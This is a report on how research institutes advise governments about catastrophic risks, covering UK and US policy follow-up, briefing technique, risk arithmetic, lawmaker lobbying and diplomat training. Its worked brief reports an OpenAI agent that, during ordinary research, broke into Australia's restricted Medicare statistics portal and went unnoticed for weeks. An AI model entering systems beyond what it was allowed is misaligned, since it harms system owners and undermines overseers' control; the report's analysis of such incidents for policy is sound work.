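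The committee also wanted the risk assessment to look five years ahead, and 15 years ahead for slow, unlikely or especially serious risks. The government offered up to five years where appropriate, but no more than two for malicious acts, because it thought longer assessments too uncertain. That limit would leave little room for researchers who worry about what terrorists could do with biotechnology or AI in ten years.

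One rejected proposal would have legally required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. Ministers thought this was unnecessary and that publishing the plans would pose a security risk. The other concerned pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

By January 2023, when the Lords debated the report, the Cabinet Office had a new resilience directorate, which the minister described in the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). In July 2025, under the next government, the Cabinet Office announced a resilience action plan, an analysis of chronic risks and a progress report on the country's Biological Security Strategy (*UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2025). The peers had asked for better treatment of slow-moving risks and for a way to track that strategy. Ministers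 had said in 2022 that they intended to propose a UK Resilience Academy, and it had a website by April 2025, according to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response*.

The government has offered weaker independent scrutiny than the peers wanted. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said in April 2026 that the government had committed to convening independent panels to examine risks to the whole system. He presented the panels as a response to the public inquiry into Covid. They may criticise the government's plans, but they are not a standing auditor with the power to inspect departments.

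Individual departments still carry most of the responsibility. In June 2026 Angela Eagle, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Commons that the risk assessment made lead departments clearly accountable for every risk (Westminster Brief, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). The peers had complained in 2021 that departments failed to plan for risks they did not lead on.

In July 2026 the government added seven risks to the public register, including interference in the democratic process and various cyber threats. A minister also gave Parliament an annual statement on resilience, which comes close to the yearly debate the government had accepted in 2022. Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. New technologies often enter a risk register this way, as something that worsens a threat a department already handles.

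Similar wording is weak evidence of how much the committee contributed to these changes. The peers called for a "whole of society" approach to resilience, and a progress report by the UK Government (2026) uses the same phrase in the action plan's aims. But the government had used it in a call for evidence before the peers reported. A reasonable guess is that the inquiry helped officials who already wanted these changes and had little effect on other officials.

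Another Lords committee was taking evidence on national resilience in July 2026. The House of Lords' *Upcoming events* page lists Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office among the committee's witnesses. He was also the first witness at the earlier inquiry, in November 2020.

### The United States and Latin America

In the US, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act added the definition of existential risk to the U.S. Code and required the assessment that RAND published in 2024. RAND already ran a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, so the department could turn to it for the work. Other institutes probably had their best chance to influence the assessment earlier, while congressional staff were deciding which questions to write into the bill.

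A legal duty is harder to avoid than a recommendation. British ministers could agree in principle and do nothing more, but American officials had to produce an assessment. Assessing a risk doesn't reduce it, though. The Act also required officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal emergency plans, and then to test it in an exercise. An agency can publish an excellent assessment and change nothing else, so any effect of RAND's work is best judged by those plans and exercises. The assessments are ten years apart, so an institute that thinks RAND misjudged a risk may have to wait until the 2030s for the next one.

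The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works in Spanish, on Spain and Latin America. One of its early projects was a proposal for feeding Argentina if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption darkened the sky and ruined harvests. It wrote the proposal with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

The subject suited Argentina. The country can do little to prevent a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, but it grows far more food than its people eat, and in such a crisis it would have to make decisions about crops, rationing and exports. Much of the benefit of planning would also stay in the country.

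Most research on existential risk is in English, but an official in Buenos Aires who wants to send a paper up to the minister needs one that everyone who handles it can read comfortably. Even with a finished plan, a small institute still has to find an official willing to adopt it, and it may soon have to find another if senior staff change with each government.

### Why advice waits for a crisis

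Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when a government is ready to act on a subject. In the well-known account by John Kingdon, an American scholar of how issues reach the political agenda, a window opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. Overnight, a crisis can draw attention to a problem and give politicians a reason to act, but a workable proposal may take years to develop, so ministers who need to act quickly tend to use one that already exists.

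Covid is the obvious example. The UK had both warnings and plans before 2020, and the pandemic made them much harder to ignore. For a decade the country had ranked a pandemic in the highest tier of security risks, but its planners mainly expected influenza. According to the 2017 public risk register, a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. In the debate of January 2023, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The UK also had a Biological Security Strategy, but the peers found that the country had not implemented it.

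The Lords committee held its first hearing less than six weeks after it was appointed. Rhodes and Millett could contribute because they had worked on pandemics for years and had already explained the subject to parliamentarians. Anyone who began research that autumn would have struggled to finish in time.

But a window favours proposals about the kind of disaster that has just happened. Ministers answered several of the committee's proposals by saying they would wait for the Covid inquiry's findings, and the peers had to stress that a pandemic was only one of many risks. Researchers on volcanoes or AI can still use such a moment if they propose measures, such as regular exercises, that help with several dangers. They may not have long, since thirteen months passed between the committee's report and the Lords debate on it.

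To be ready, the institute therefore needs a written proposal and must also know which official could approve it, what it would cost and whether the facts behind it have changed. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to watch the policy calendar and, when they ask for money, to name other areas that could receive less. Most advocates would rather not make enemies by suggesting cuts, but the finance ministry is likely to ask what could be cut.

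Institutes cannot wait for an extinction event to prompt action, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. For existential risks, they have to use near misses and smaller disasters, or persuade legislators to act without either. The AI incidents of 2026 may have created such an opportunity, in which case it will mostly benefit proposals written before the summer.

### Laboratories and individual scientists

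Institutes now have competition in advising governments. At the Lords committee's session on AI, the witnesses were two Cambridge researchers, a manager from Rolls-Royce's data business and a journalist from the Financial Times. No company that builds frontier AI appears by name anywhere in the list of witnesses. By 2026 AI laboratories and well-known scientists were briefing governments directly. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave a closed briefing to members of Congress.

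A laboratory can tell a government things that nobody outside knows, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests. But it also sells the product, and any rule that follows will affect its profits. Hinton has no product to sell, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. A scientist of his standing can get a meeting that an institute might spend years arranging, but he doesn't have an institute's staff to answer follow-up questions or comment on a draft amendment. Politicians impressed by a Nobel laureate may also forget to ask who disagrees with him. A closed session lets politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment, but nobody else can check what they heard.

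Institutes are slower and less famous, but they can compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, which a laboratory has little reason to do. They can also go through a laboratory's claims and tell officials what is missing. They should be able to outlast a change of minister, although the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute shows this is not guaranteed.

### Matching the route to the decision

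Rios Rojas and colleagues think that one parliamentarian who devotes real energy to a subject is worth far more than several who would merely vote for it. Rees's part in the Lords inquiry supports this view. But an institute that depends on one ally can lose its access at the next election or retirement, so it is safer to have several routes open. CSER has also built a standing forum for researchers and officials. The forum's organisers, Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, warn in *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* that it would be naive to expect such a forum to solve complex global problems alone.

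An institute should begin with the decision it wants to influence and the date of that decision. Suppose a small institute wants its country's risk register to include a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, and the next revision is a year away. A commissioned study would probably finish too late, and so would a parliamentary inquiry unless one were already under way. If the government is consulting on the revision, the institute can put its argument on record within a few weeks by submitting a written response. It can then ask the office that keeps the register for a meeting, preferably through an organisation the officials already trust, and bring a scenario drafted in the register's format.

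If the office says no, the institute could give the same scenario to a member of parliament and suggest a question to the minister. That would be lobbying, and the officials who turned the scenario down may be less willing to meet the institute again. The institute should decide before the first meeting whether it is prepared to lobby.

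## Preparing and giving a briefing on catastrophic risk

Once an official has agreed to a meeting, most of the briefer's work is deciding what to leave out, because a minister may read two pages beforehand and give the subject half an hour between unrelated appointments. The briefer finds out what the official has to decide, gathers the relevant evidence, and states the risk and its uncertainty. The briefer then sets out the options, rehearses answers to likely objections, gives the briefing and follows up.

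### Finding the decision

A foreign minister may have to decide whether to sign a joint statement, what to tell her delegation in Geneva, or whether to raise a subject with a visiting counterpart, but not whether AI is dangerous in general. The briefer should ask her office what the decision is, when she has to make it, who else must agree and what she has already heard. If no decision is pending, it is better to offer a short background talk and ask what is coming up than to invent urgency.

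The content of a briefing depends mostly on the decision it is meant to inform. If the minister is choosing whether to discuss AI incidents with Australia next week, she needs to know what Australia has done and what she could propose, but not when AI is forecast to surpass human scientists.

The options in a briefing should reflect the official's powers. A foreign minister can write to a company, instruct an ambassador or start talks with other governments. She can't order a foreign developer to change how it trains its models, and new duties on companies at home usually need another ministry and a law. An option that depends on someone else should name that person's office. One option should always be to do nothing new, because that is what will happen if the meeting ends without a decision.

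### What an AI briefing can rest on

The best single source for most AI briefings is the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, and more than 100 experts contributed. Some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which suits a briefer who wants to keep evidence separate from advice. Its main weakness by late 2026 is that the second edition predates that summer's incidents.

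Public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models, in some cases before release. These evaluations are good evidence of what a model can do but poor evidence of how often it will cause harm outside the laboratory. When a model fails at a task, the testers may simply not have found the right method. A briefer who cites an evaluation should give the model's name, the date and whether the developer's safeguards were switched on. Otherwise, a minister who hears about a dangerous ability will assume that anybody with a subscription can use it.

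Reports of real-world AI incidents are incomplete. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, got into a restricted Australian government website. OpenAI's security staff found this only afterwards, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies that haven't searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so if an official asks how many there have been, the briefer can only give a minimum.

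### Presenting a small probability

Officials often hear a risk as an annual figure, such as 0.1 per cent, and reasonably conclude that it can wait. To convert it to a longer period, begin with the chance that nothing happens. If the probability of a catastrophe in one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

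1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 100 years, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

| Chance per year | Over a 4-year term | Over 10 years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Multiplying the annual figure by the number of years works when the result is small. It gives 10 per cent for the middle row, which is close enough for a conversation, but 100 per cent for the bottom row, which is badly wrong.

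The choice of period can persuade people by itself. "One in a thousand" a year sounds negligible and "almost one in ten" a century sounds alarming, although here they express the same assumption. A fair brief gives both figures and the one for the period the decision covers, which would be 1 per cent for a vaccine stockpile that lasts ten years. It also helps to use whole numbers, such as "in 1,000 centuries with this level of risk, about 95 would contain a catastrophe". The brief has to say what counts as a catastrophe in the same sentence as the figure, because thresholds differ so much.

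The formula holds only if *p* stays constant and each year is independent of the others. These assumptions are tolerable for asteroids or large eruptions, where the physical process hardly changes within a century, but both fail for AI.

The annual risk is unlikely to be constant because the systems, their safeguards and the number of people who use them change every few months. If the risk is 0.1 per cent this year and doubles annually, the total after five years is about 3.1 per cent, six times the 0.5 per cent that a constant rate would give. The annual risk could also fall if developers solve the main technical problems or governments act on good advice.

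The risks in different years aren't independent, because the same unknown facts affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is hard to control, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and a 90 per cent chance that it is easy to control and carries no risk. The average risk for the first year is 0.1 per cent. If control is hard, the risk over a century is 63.4 per cent, so the overall risk is a tenth of that, or 6.3 per cent. Treating the years as independent would give 9.5 per cent. Each year without a catastrophe would also be slight evidence that control is easy. For AI, it is usually more honest to quote an estimate for a stated period, with its author and date, than to build one up from an annual rate.

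### Showing disagreement

Those estimates vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, spent months debating risks to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The debate changed their estimates little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but the question also covered permanent and severe loss of human control and had no deadline.

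Part of the spread in estimates comes from these differences in the question, but more of it comes from having no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Forecasters have to choose a comparison instead, and someone who thinks of AI as another industrial technology will start from a far lower number than someone who thinks of it as a more intelligent species. They also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people would notice trouble in time to stop it. Specialists in AI risk were also probably worried about it before they chose to work on it.

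When experts disagree about a risk, it is more useful to give both ends of the range, say who holds each view, and explain which assumptions each depends on. The International AI Safety Report did roughly this in 2025. On whether people might lose control of AI within several years, it reported that some experts found this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. A briefer who says only that experts differ can obscure the risk, and quoting only the most frightening estimate can hide the disagreement. Averaging the estimates is not much better, since the average may be a figure nobody believes.

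The briefer should then check whether the disagreement matters to the decision. Suppose one group puts the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion at 0.4 per cent and another at 3 per cent, and a measure would cut that chance by a twentieth. The measure's expected benefit is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of the disaster. If it costs $10 million, it breaks even at 0.2 per cent, so both groups should support it and the minister doesn't have to choose between their estimates. If it costs $50 million, it breaks even at 1 per cent, so only the second group should support it. The minister needs to spend part of her half hour on why the groups disagree only in the second case.

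### Two pages and thirty minutes

A two-page brief holds about 800 words. This is one workable way to divide it:

| Part | Space | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Two lines | What the official has to decide, and by when |
| Main point | Three or four lines | What she should remember if she reads nothing else |
| Facts | A third of a page | Dated events and findings, each with its source |
| Inferences | A quarter of a page | What the briefer concludes, why, and how confidently |
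| Unknowns | A quarter of a page | What could change the conclusion |
| Options | Two thirds of a page | Action, cost, who must agree, main drawback |
| Interests and values | Two lines | Who pays the institute, and any moral assumption that affects the ranking |
| Contact | One line | Someone who can answer questions that day |

Separating facts from inferences matters more than the exact lengths. An official may repeat a sentence from the brief in parliament, and she needs to know whether it states a documented fact or someone's inference.

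The meeting should not be a reading of the paper. A possible plan is:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Introductions, and a check that the decision and the time available haven't changed |
| 3–10 | The problem in plain words, with one example and the size of the risk |
| 10–20 | The official's questions |
| 20–27 | The options |
| 27–30 | Who will send what to whom, and when |

If the minister arrives late and has only ten minutes, the briefer gives the main point and goes straight to the options. This is easier with two people, since the second can take notes and watch the time.

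### A worked brief on the Medicare incident

Suppose a foreign minister in a country without a leading AI company will meet her Australian counterpart in mid-December 2026. She has to decide whether to propose joint work on AI incidents. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and Services Australia is the agency that runs it. The facts in her brief could be these:

- Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data, as Information Age reports from documents tabled in parliament.
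- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.
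- On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including that it consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. It did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The brief should keep the words "OpenAI said" in the third item, because what OpenAI told the agency does not yet establish what the agent did. Small conflicts between sources need the same care. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy, since it was still 18 June in the United States.

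The briefer could infer with fair confidence that nobody told the agent to break in. The task was ordinary research, and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But that confidence depends largely on the company's own account. Agents have plausibly also entered other governments' systems unnoticed, because Australia did not detect this one until OpenAI wrote. The incident shows that an agent with a harmless assignment can get past a security barrier, and that its developer may not know for weeks. It does not show that AI is about to cause a catastrophe.

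Up to 54 days passed between the access and OpenAI's internal record of it. The email came 29 days later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after that. A law requiring prompt notice would have shortened only the 29-day delay. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, and an inbox monitored around the clock might have shortened the last.

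The unknowns include what the review found and whether it confirmed OpenAI's account of the files. Nobody has published the terms of the law the Australian government plans to introduce in 2027. Above all, the minister does not know whether an AI agent has been inside her own government's systems.

| Option | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the Australian bill | Nothing | Any past access at home stays undiscovered |
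| Ask OpenAI and other developers whether their reviews found activity on the country's systems, and give them an emergency contact | A letter from the minister, and a cyber agency to staff the contact | Companies may refuse or answer in part |
| Propose common rules with Australia on how soon developers must notify governments, and whom | Diplomats' time now, legislation later | Slow, and companies may look less hard for incidents they would have to report |

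If the minister asks which she should choose, the letter is the obvious first step. It is cheap and leaves the other options open.

She or her staff may object that this was an ordinary security flaw. In part it was, and a human intruder might have used it too. They may also say that the harm was slight, which seems right on the public evidence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct implications "minor". By comparison, a 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed the data of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail. A brief that relied on the damage would therefore not persuade them. The better reply is that no person chose to attack, so methods of deterring criminals and foreign spies may not work.

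Word choice also matters. The Australian government's statement referred to a "rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites, which suggests malice. OpenAI's email referred to a "security vulnerability", which suggests a fault in someone else's software. A briefer could instead say that "an AI agent entered a restricted system without permission", which avoids both suggestions.

### What to leave out

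An information hazard is a harm that could follow from spreading true information, even from a warning. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying such weapons were easy to make. Alan Cullison, a journalist who bought one of the group's computers in Kabul, published the memo in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

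The usual test is whether the official needs the detail to make a decision. A minister considering a pandemic exercise needs to know how fast a modified pathogen might spread and how many people could fall ill, but not which modification would make this possible. In the Medicare case, she needs to know that the agent got in without a password, but not the instructions it sent to the server, which might work on similar software in her own country. The briefer can pass those instructions separately to her cyber agency, which does need them.

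The brief should say that it omits some technical detail and tell the official who can get it, because people can't fix a weakness they have never heard of and she can't question evidence she hasn't seen. Avoiding embarrassment doesn't justify leaving something out. According to Information Age, the tabled messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. That was a problem of timing and politics, but officials can easily describe such problems as security issues. Almost 100 pages of emails and texts became public after a senator asked for them, so a briefer should also expect strangers to read the brief one day.

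### What ControlAI learned from UK lawmakers

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is one of the fullest public accounts of this kind of work. In it, García Martínez describes meetings she held with lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third of the lawmakers were MPs, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff alone. Two people usually gave each briefing, which lasted 45 minutes.

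She began by looking for lawmakers interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. More agreed to meet than she had expected. She sent repeated reminders to those who didn't answer, and says nobody was angry about it. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask who else might be interested.

She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, mostly busy with constituents, so nobody in the office had time to study the subject. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Lawmakers were glad they could ask "silly questions".

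One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which said that AI poses an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. She held more than 70 meetings, so that is around two dozen supporters, which is a lot for such a strongly worded campaign. But she doesn't say how many lawmakers the group contacted. If it wrote to 200, about 12 per cent became supporters, and if it wrote to 700, about 3 per cent did. Lawmakers who accept a meeting on AI risk may also be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and they can sign a statement they agree with without understanding the issue well.

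ControlAI counts that agreement as success. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff in the United States since mid-2025 on the need to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI worldwide. It describes itself as strictly non-partisan, and it may well be, but it wants a particular outcome. This is lobbying by the rough test that a briefer should be able to regard either decision as a success, though that isn't improper as long as the lawmakers know it.

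Much of her advice works for institutes too. She tells briefers to replace jargon with plain explanations and to keep about 80 per cent of a pitch fixed while experimenting with the rest. She also recommends testing new arguments on staff, who ask more questions and are franker than their employers. She warns against frantic note-taking, which once made a parliamentarian uneasy.

Her way of opening needs more caution. She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets them read the names. This works because a lawmaker has no reason to trust a stranger's opinion on extinction. But the list doesn't show how likely the danger is, and it leaves out the scientists who declined to sign. An institute can start with the statement if it then covers the mechanism, the evidence and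 the best-known critics. She also brings polls that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. Politicians can use these polls to judge what voters want, but a briefing shouldn't present them as evidence of the risk.

García Martínez also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before people use them. She notes that the conversation can drift off to bridges. Another drawback is that engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but there is no agreed test that would prove an advanced AI system safe. A lawmaker who accepts the comparison may require such a test without realizing that this would in effect ban these systems. The briefer should explain this to her before an opponent does.

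### Two objections to rehearse

Some of the hardest objections come from other researchers on catastrophic risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that much of the field depends on moral views that few people share. Defining "existential risk" as the loss of humanity's potential requires a view of what that potential is. In their account, influential researchers have assumed a future of advanced technology and vast numbers of people, and have given great weight to those possible people. A government that takes the field's advice may unknowingly adopt these assumptions, which voters never had a say in.

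How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 1 percentage point, and another cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 points. With 8 billion people alive, each saves an expected 8 million lives. Someone who counts only people alive today has no reason to prefer either measure, but someone who also counts future generations will strongly prefer the second. Cremer and Kemp are right about such cases, because the ranking is a moral judgement and a brief that presents it as a technical finding misleads the minister.

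The objection has much less force for many decisions. The minister can write to AI companies about the Medicare incident whatever she thinks about people in the distant future, and cost-benefit arguments that ignore future generations already support a good deal of spending. A briefer can respond by ranking the options by their effect on people alive today, and adding a line if counting future people would change the order. This answers the "undeclared" part of the objection. Cremer and Kemp also want the researchers to be more representative of the public, but one briefer can do little about that.

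Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry's *Existential security* (2023) raises a concern about power. It draws on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders turn a subject into a matter of survival and then claim exceptional powers to deal with it. When the thing to be protected is all of humanity, it becomes difficult to say which measures would go too far. For example, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers whether constant surveillance of everyone might be needed if individuals could easily build devastating weapons, though it also discusses the dangers of such a system.

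Australia's response to the Medicare incident is a small test of this argument. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, took part in the review, and the public has seen the review's recommendations but not its findings. That fits Hobson and Corry's concern. But so far the response looks more like ordinary regulation than emergency rule, because the government plans to put its new rules through parliament and they would mainly constrain AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that one recommendation is for officials to consider a new offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Another is to protect companies that disclose incidents, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use such reports.

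Security agencies will deal with AI whether or not researchers brief anyone, so avoiding the language of security wouldn't remove the danger. But a briefer can examine the state's powers as critically as the company's conduct. If an option gives an agency new authority, the briefer should also specify who supervises the agency and when the authority ends. If a measure needs secrecy, the briefer should explain how parliament could still check it. The briefer should not call an incident like the one in Australia "existential" when the known harm was small.

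### Following up

The briefer should send a follow-up note on the day of the meeting, answering any open questions, correcting any overstatements, and repeating who agreed to do what. If a ministry has said no, the briefer should respect that answer unless the facts change, although García Martínez recommends persistence.

Facts can change after a briefing. In September Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay in notifying the government. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported the company's apology on the 29th, and White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament. Someone who briefed a minister that month would probably have described the delay as the company's fault. The documents tabled on 23 November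 showed that nine days of the delay had passed inside the Australian government. Sending a short correction to everyone who received the original brief would take an hour and would keep a minister from repeating the old version to her Australian counterpart.

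## Designing a training course for diplomats

Unlike a briefing, which helps one official with one decision, a course prepares diplomats for negotiations that may not be scheduled yet. The designer should therefore start with what participants must be able to do afterwards. For catastrophic risks, they should be able to question a technical claim, judge how a draft text would affect risk, report home accurately and negotiate.

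### What participants should be able to do

Suppose a company tells a UN meeting that testers tried 100 times to make its model misbehave and never succeeded. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of such attempts would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the test can't rule out a failure rate of just under 3 per cent, or nearly 30,000 failures in a million attempts. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and they will repeat whatever works. Participants don't need to remember the formula, but they should remember to ask how many attempts there were, who made them and whether the company has changed the model since.

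Reading a draft text takes a different kind of attention, because single words can weaken an obligation. An invented clause shows how: "Developers should, where appropriate, inform affected states of serious AI incidents without undue delay." "Should" creates no obligation, "where appropriate" lets the developer decide whether to inform anyone, and "serious" is undefined. The clause also doesn't say when the delay begins. A diplomat could propose "shall inform affected states within 72 hours of discovering a serious AI incident" and add a definition of "serious". But a deadline for notice wouldn't help a developer discover an incident sooner, and slow discovery was part of the delay in the Medicare case. To address that, the text would also need a duty to monitor agents and search their records.

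Reporting a meeting accurately to the capital is harder than it looks. After the same exchange, one diplomat may write "they oppose the clause" and another "their delegate said she had no instructions on the clause." A ministry that receives the first version may give up on a deal that was still possible. Trainers can test this skill by staging a short exchange, asking everyone to write a 150-word report to their capital, and comparing the results.

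Negotiating needs practice more than explanation, so it should get the largest block of time. The rest of the curriculum follows from the same list of skills:

| Unit | What it covers | Why a diplomat needs it |
|---|---|---|
| How developers build and evaluate frontier AI | Training, testing, safeguards, release | To question claims |
| Main risk pathways | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, military escalation | To judge which risks a text would reduce |
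| Other catastrophic risks | Engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large eruptions | To see links with subjects the mission already handles |
| Treaties and forums | Who has agreed to what, and where talks take place | To know where a proposal could go |
| Verification | How anyone would detect a breach | To draft commitments that states can check |
| Negotiation practice | An exercise with roles and new information | To negotiate and report under pressure |

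The technical unit can be short if it keeps to facts that affect a diplomat's choices. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. If it makes the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and keep running the model. A clause requiring developers to withdraw a dangerous model is therefore of little use once thousands of people have copies.

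The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is suitable reading for participants whose governments disagree. China, India and Kenya all nominated members of its advisory panel, so the class can use it as a common starting point.

Treaties are easier to teach through an event than through a list of institutions. One example is an outbreak that a laboratory may have caused. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state with evidence of an unusual health event that could be of international concern must share the relevant information with the organisation, whatever the event's origin. This duty can apply within days. Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to help a member that asks for assistance, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger. Any of the council's five permanent members can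 veto that decision.

For AI, participants mostly need to learn which forums discuss which issues. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that governments long focused their discussions of military AI on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 they have given more attention to other military uses of AI, in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Civilian AI has its own UN bodies, including a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

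In the verification unit, participants should ask how anyone would detect a breach of each commitment. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a large data centre, but they can't show which model the data centre is training. A finished model is also a file that somebody can copy.

### The Oxford advice and the Geneva session

A 2017 Global Priorities Project report suggested adding a one-day course on existential risk to what schools for security officials already teach. Its authors had recently taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, as part of an eight-week course called New Issues in Security. They thanked the centre's students and staff in the acknowledgements, so the session may have improved the report. They did not describe what they taught or how participants used it.

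Adding a unit to an existing course is a good idea because the course already has students, rooms and a reputation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation Switzerland set up in 1995, taught 1,960 people from more than 130 countries in 85 seminars and workshops in 2025 (GCSP 2026), or about 23 people per event. A one-day unit in ten of those events would reach about 230 people, whom a new institute might need years to recruit.

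The Oxford researchers also advised trainers to give the best available estimates of the largest risks, say honestly how uncertain those estimates are, explain why the subject matters, include steps the international community can take, and encourage participants to apply the lessons to their own jobs. Explaining why a subject matters can easily turn into persuasion. A trainer can guard against this by having participants argue the sceptical case as well, which also prepares them for colleagues who raise it.

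The hardest part is linking the course to participants' daily work. One method is to have each participant bring an unclassified text or agenda item due in the next few months. The EEAS's *Capacity Development for Digital Transformation* describes an EU-supported course with a larger assignment, in which participants draw up five-year national roadmaps for governing AI. This may suit an official who writes national strategy, but a diplomat at a permanent mission would probably get more from amending a resolution due next month.

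The researchers also suggested free online courses to reach more people. These would work well for the technical and legal units, but participants can't learn to negotiate by watching videos.

### Comparing existing programmes

The real course closest to the Oxford proposal came from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021. The institute originally planned to train diplomats and international civil servants in group decision-making and extreme risks together, according to EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It narrowed its work to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

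In February 2024 the institute taught a day-long course in New York with Costa Rica's mission and UNITAR, the UN's training institute. The sessions covered AI, its risks and opportunities, ways to govern it, and the UN's role (UNITAR, 2024). A Google DeepMind researcher joined as a guest. Participants could use the material within months because their governments were about to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation.

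Other organisers emphasise different things. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes a four-day online course that the Dutch institute taught for South-East Asian governments in December 2025. Participants worked in groups to identify the most pressing AI risks for their own institutions and practical ways to reduce them, which is close to what the Oxford researchers had recommended. *AI Governance*, from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), advertises a longer course planned with UNITAR for July 2027.

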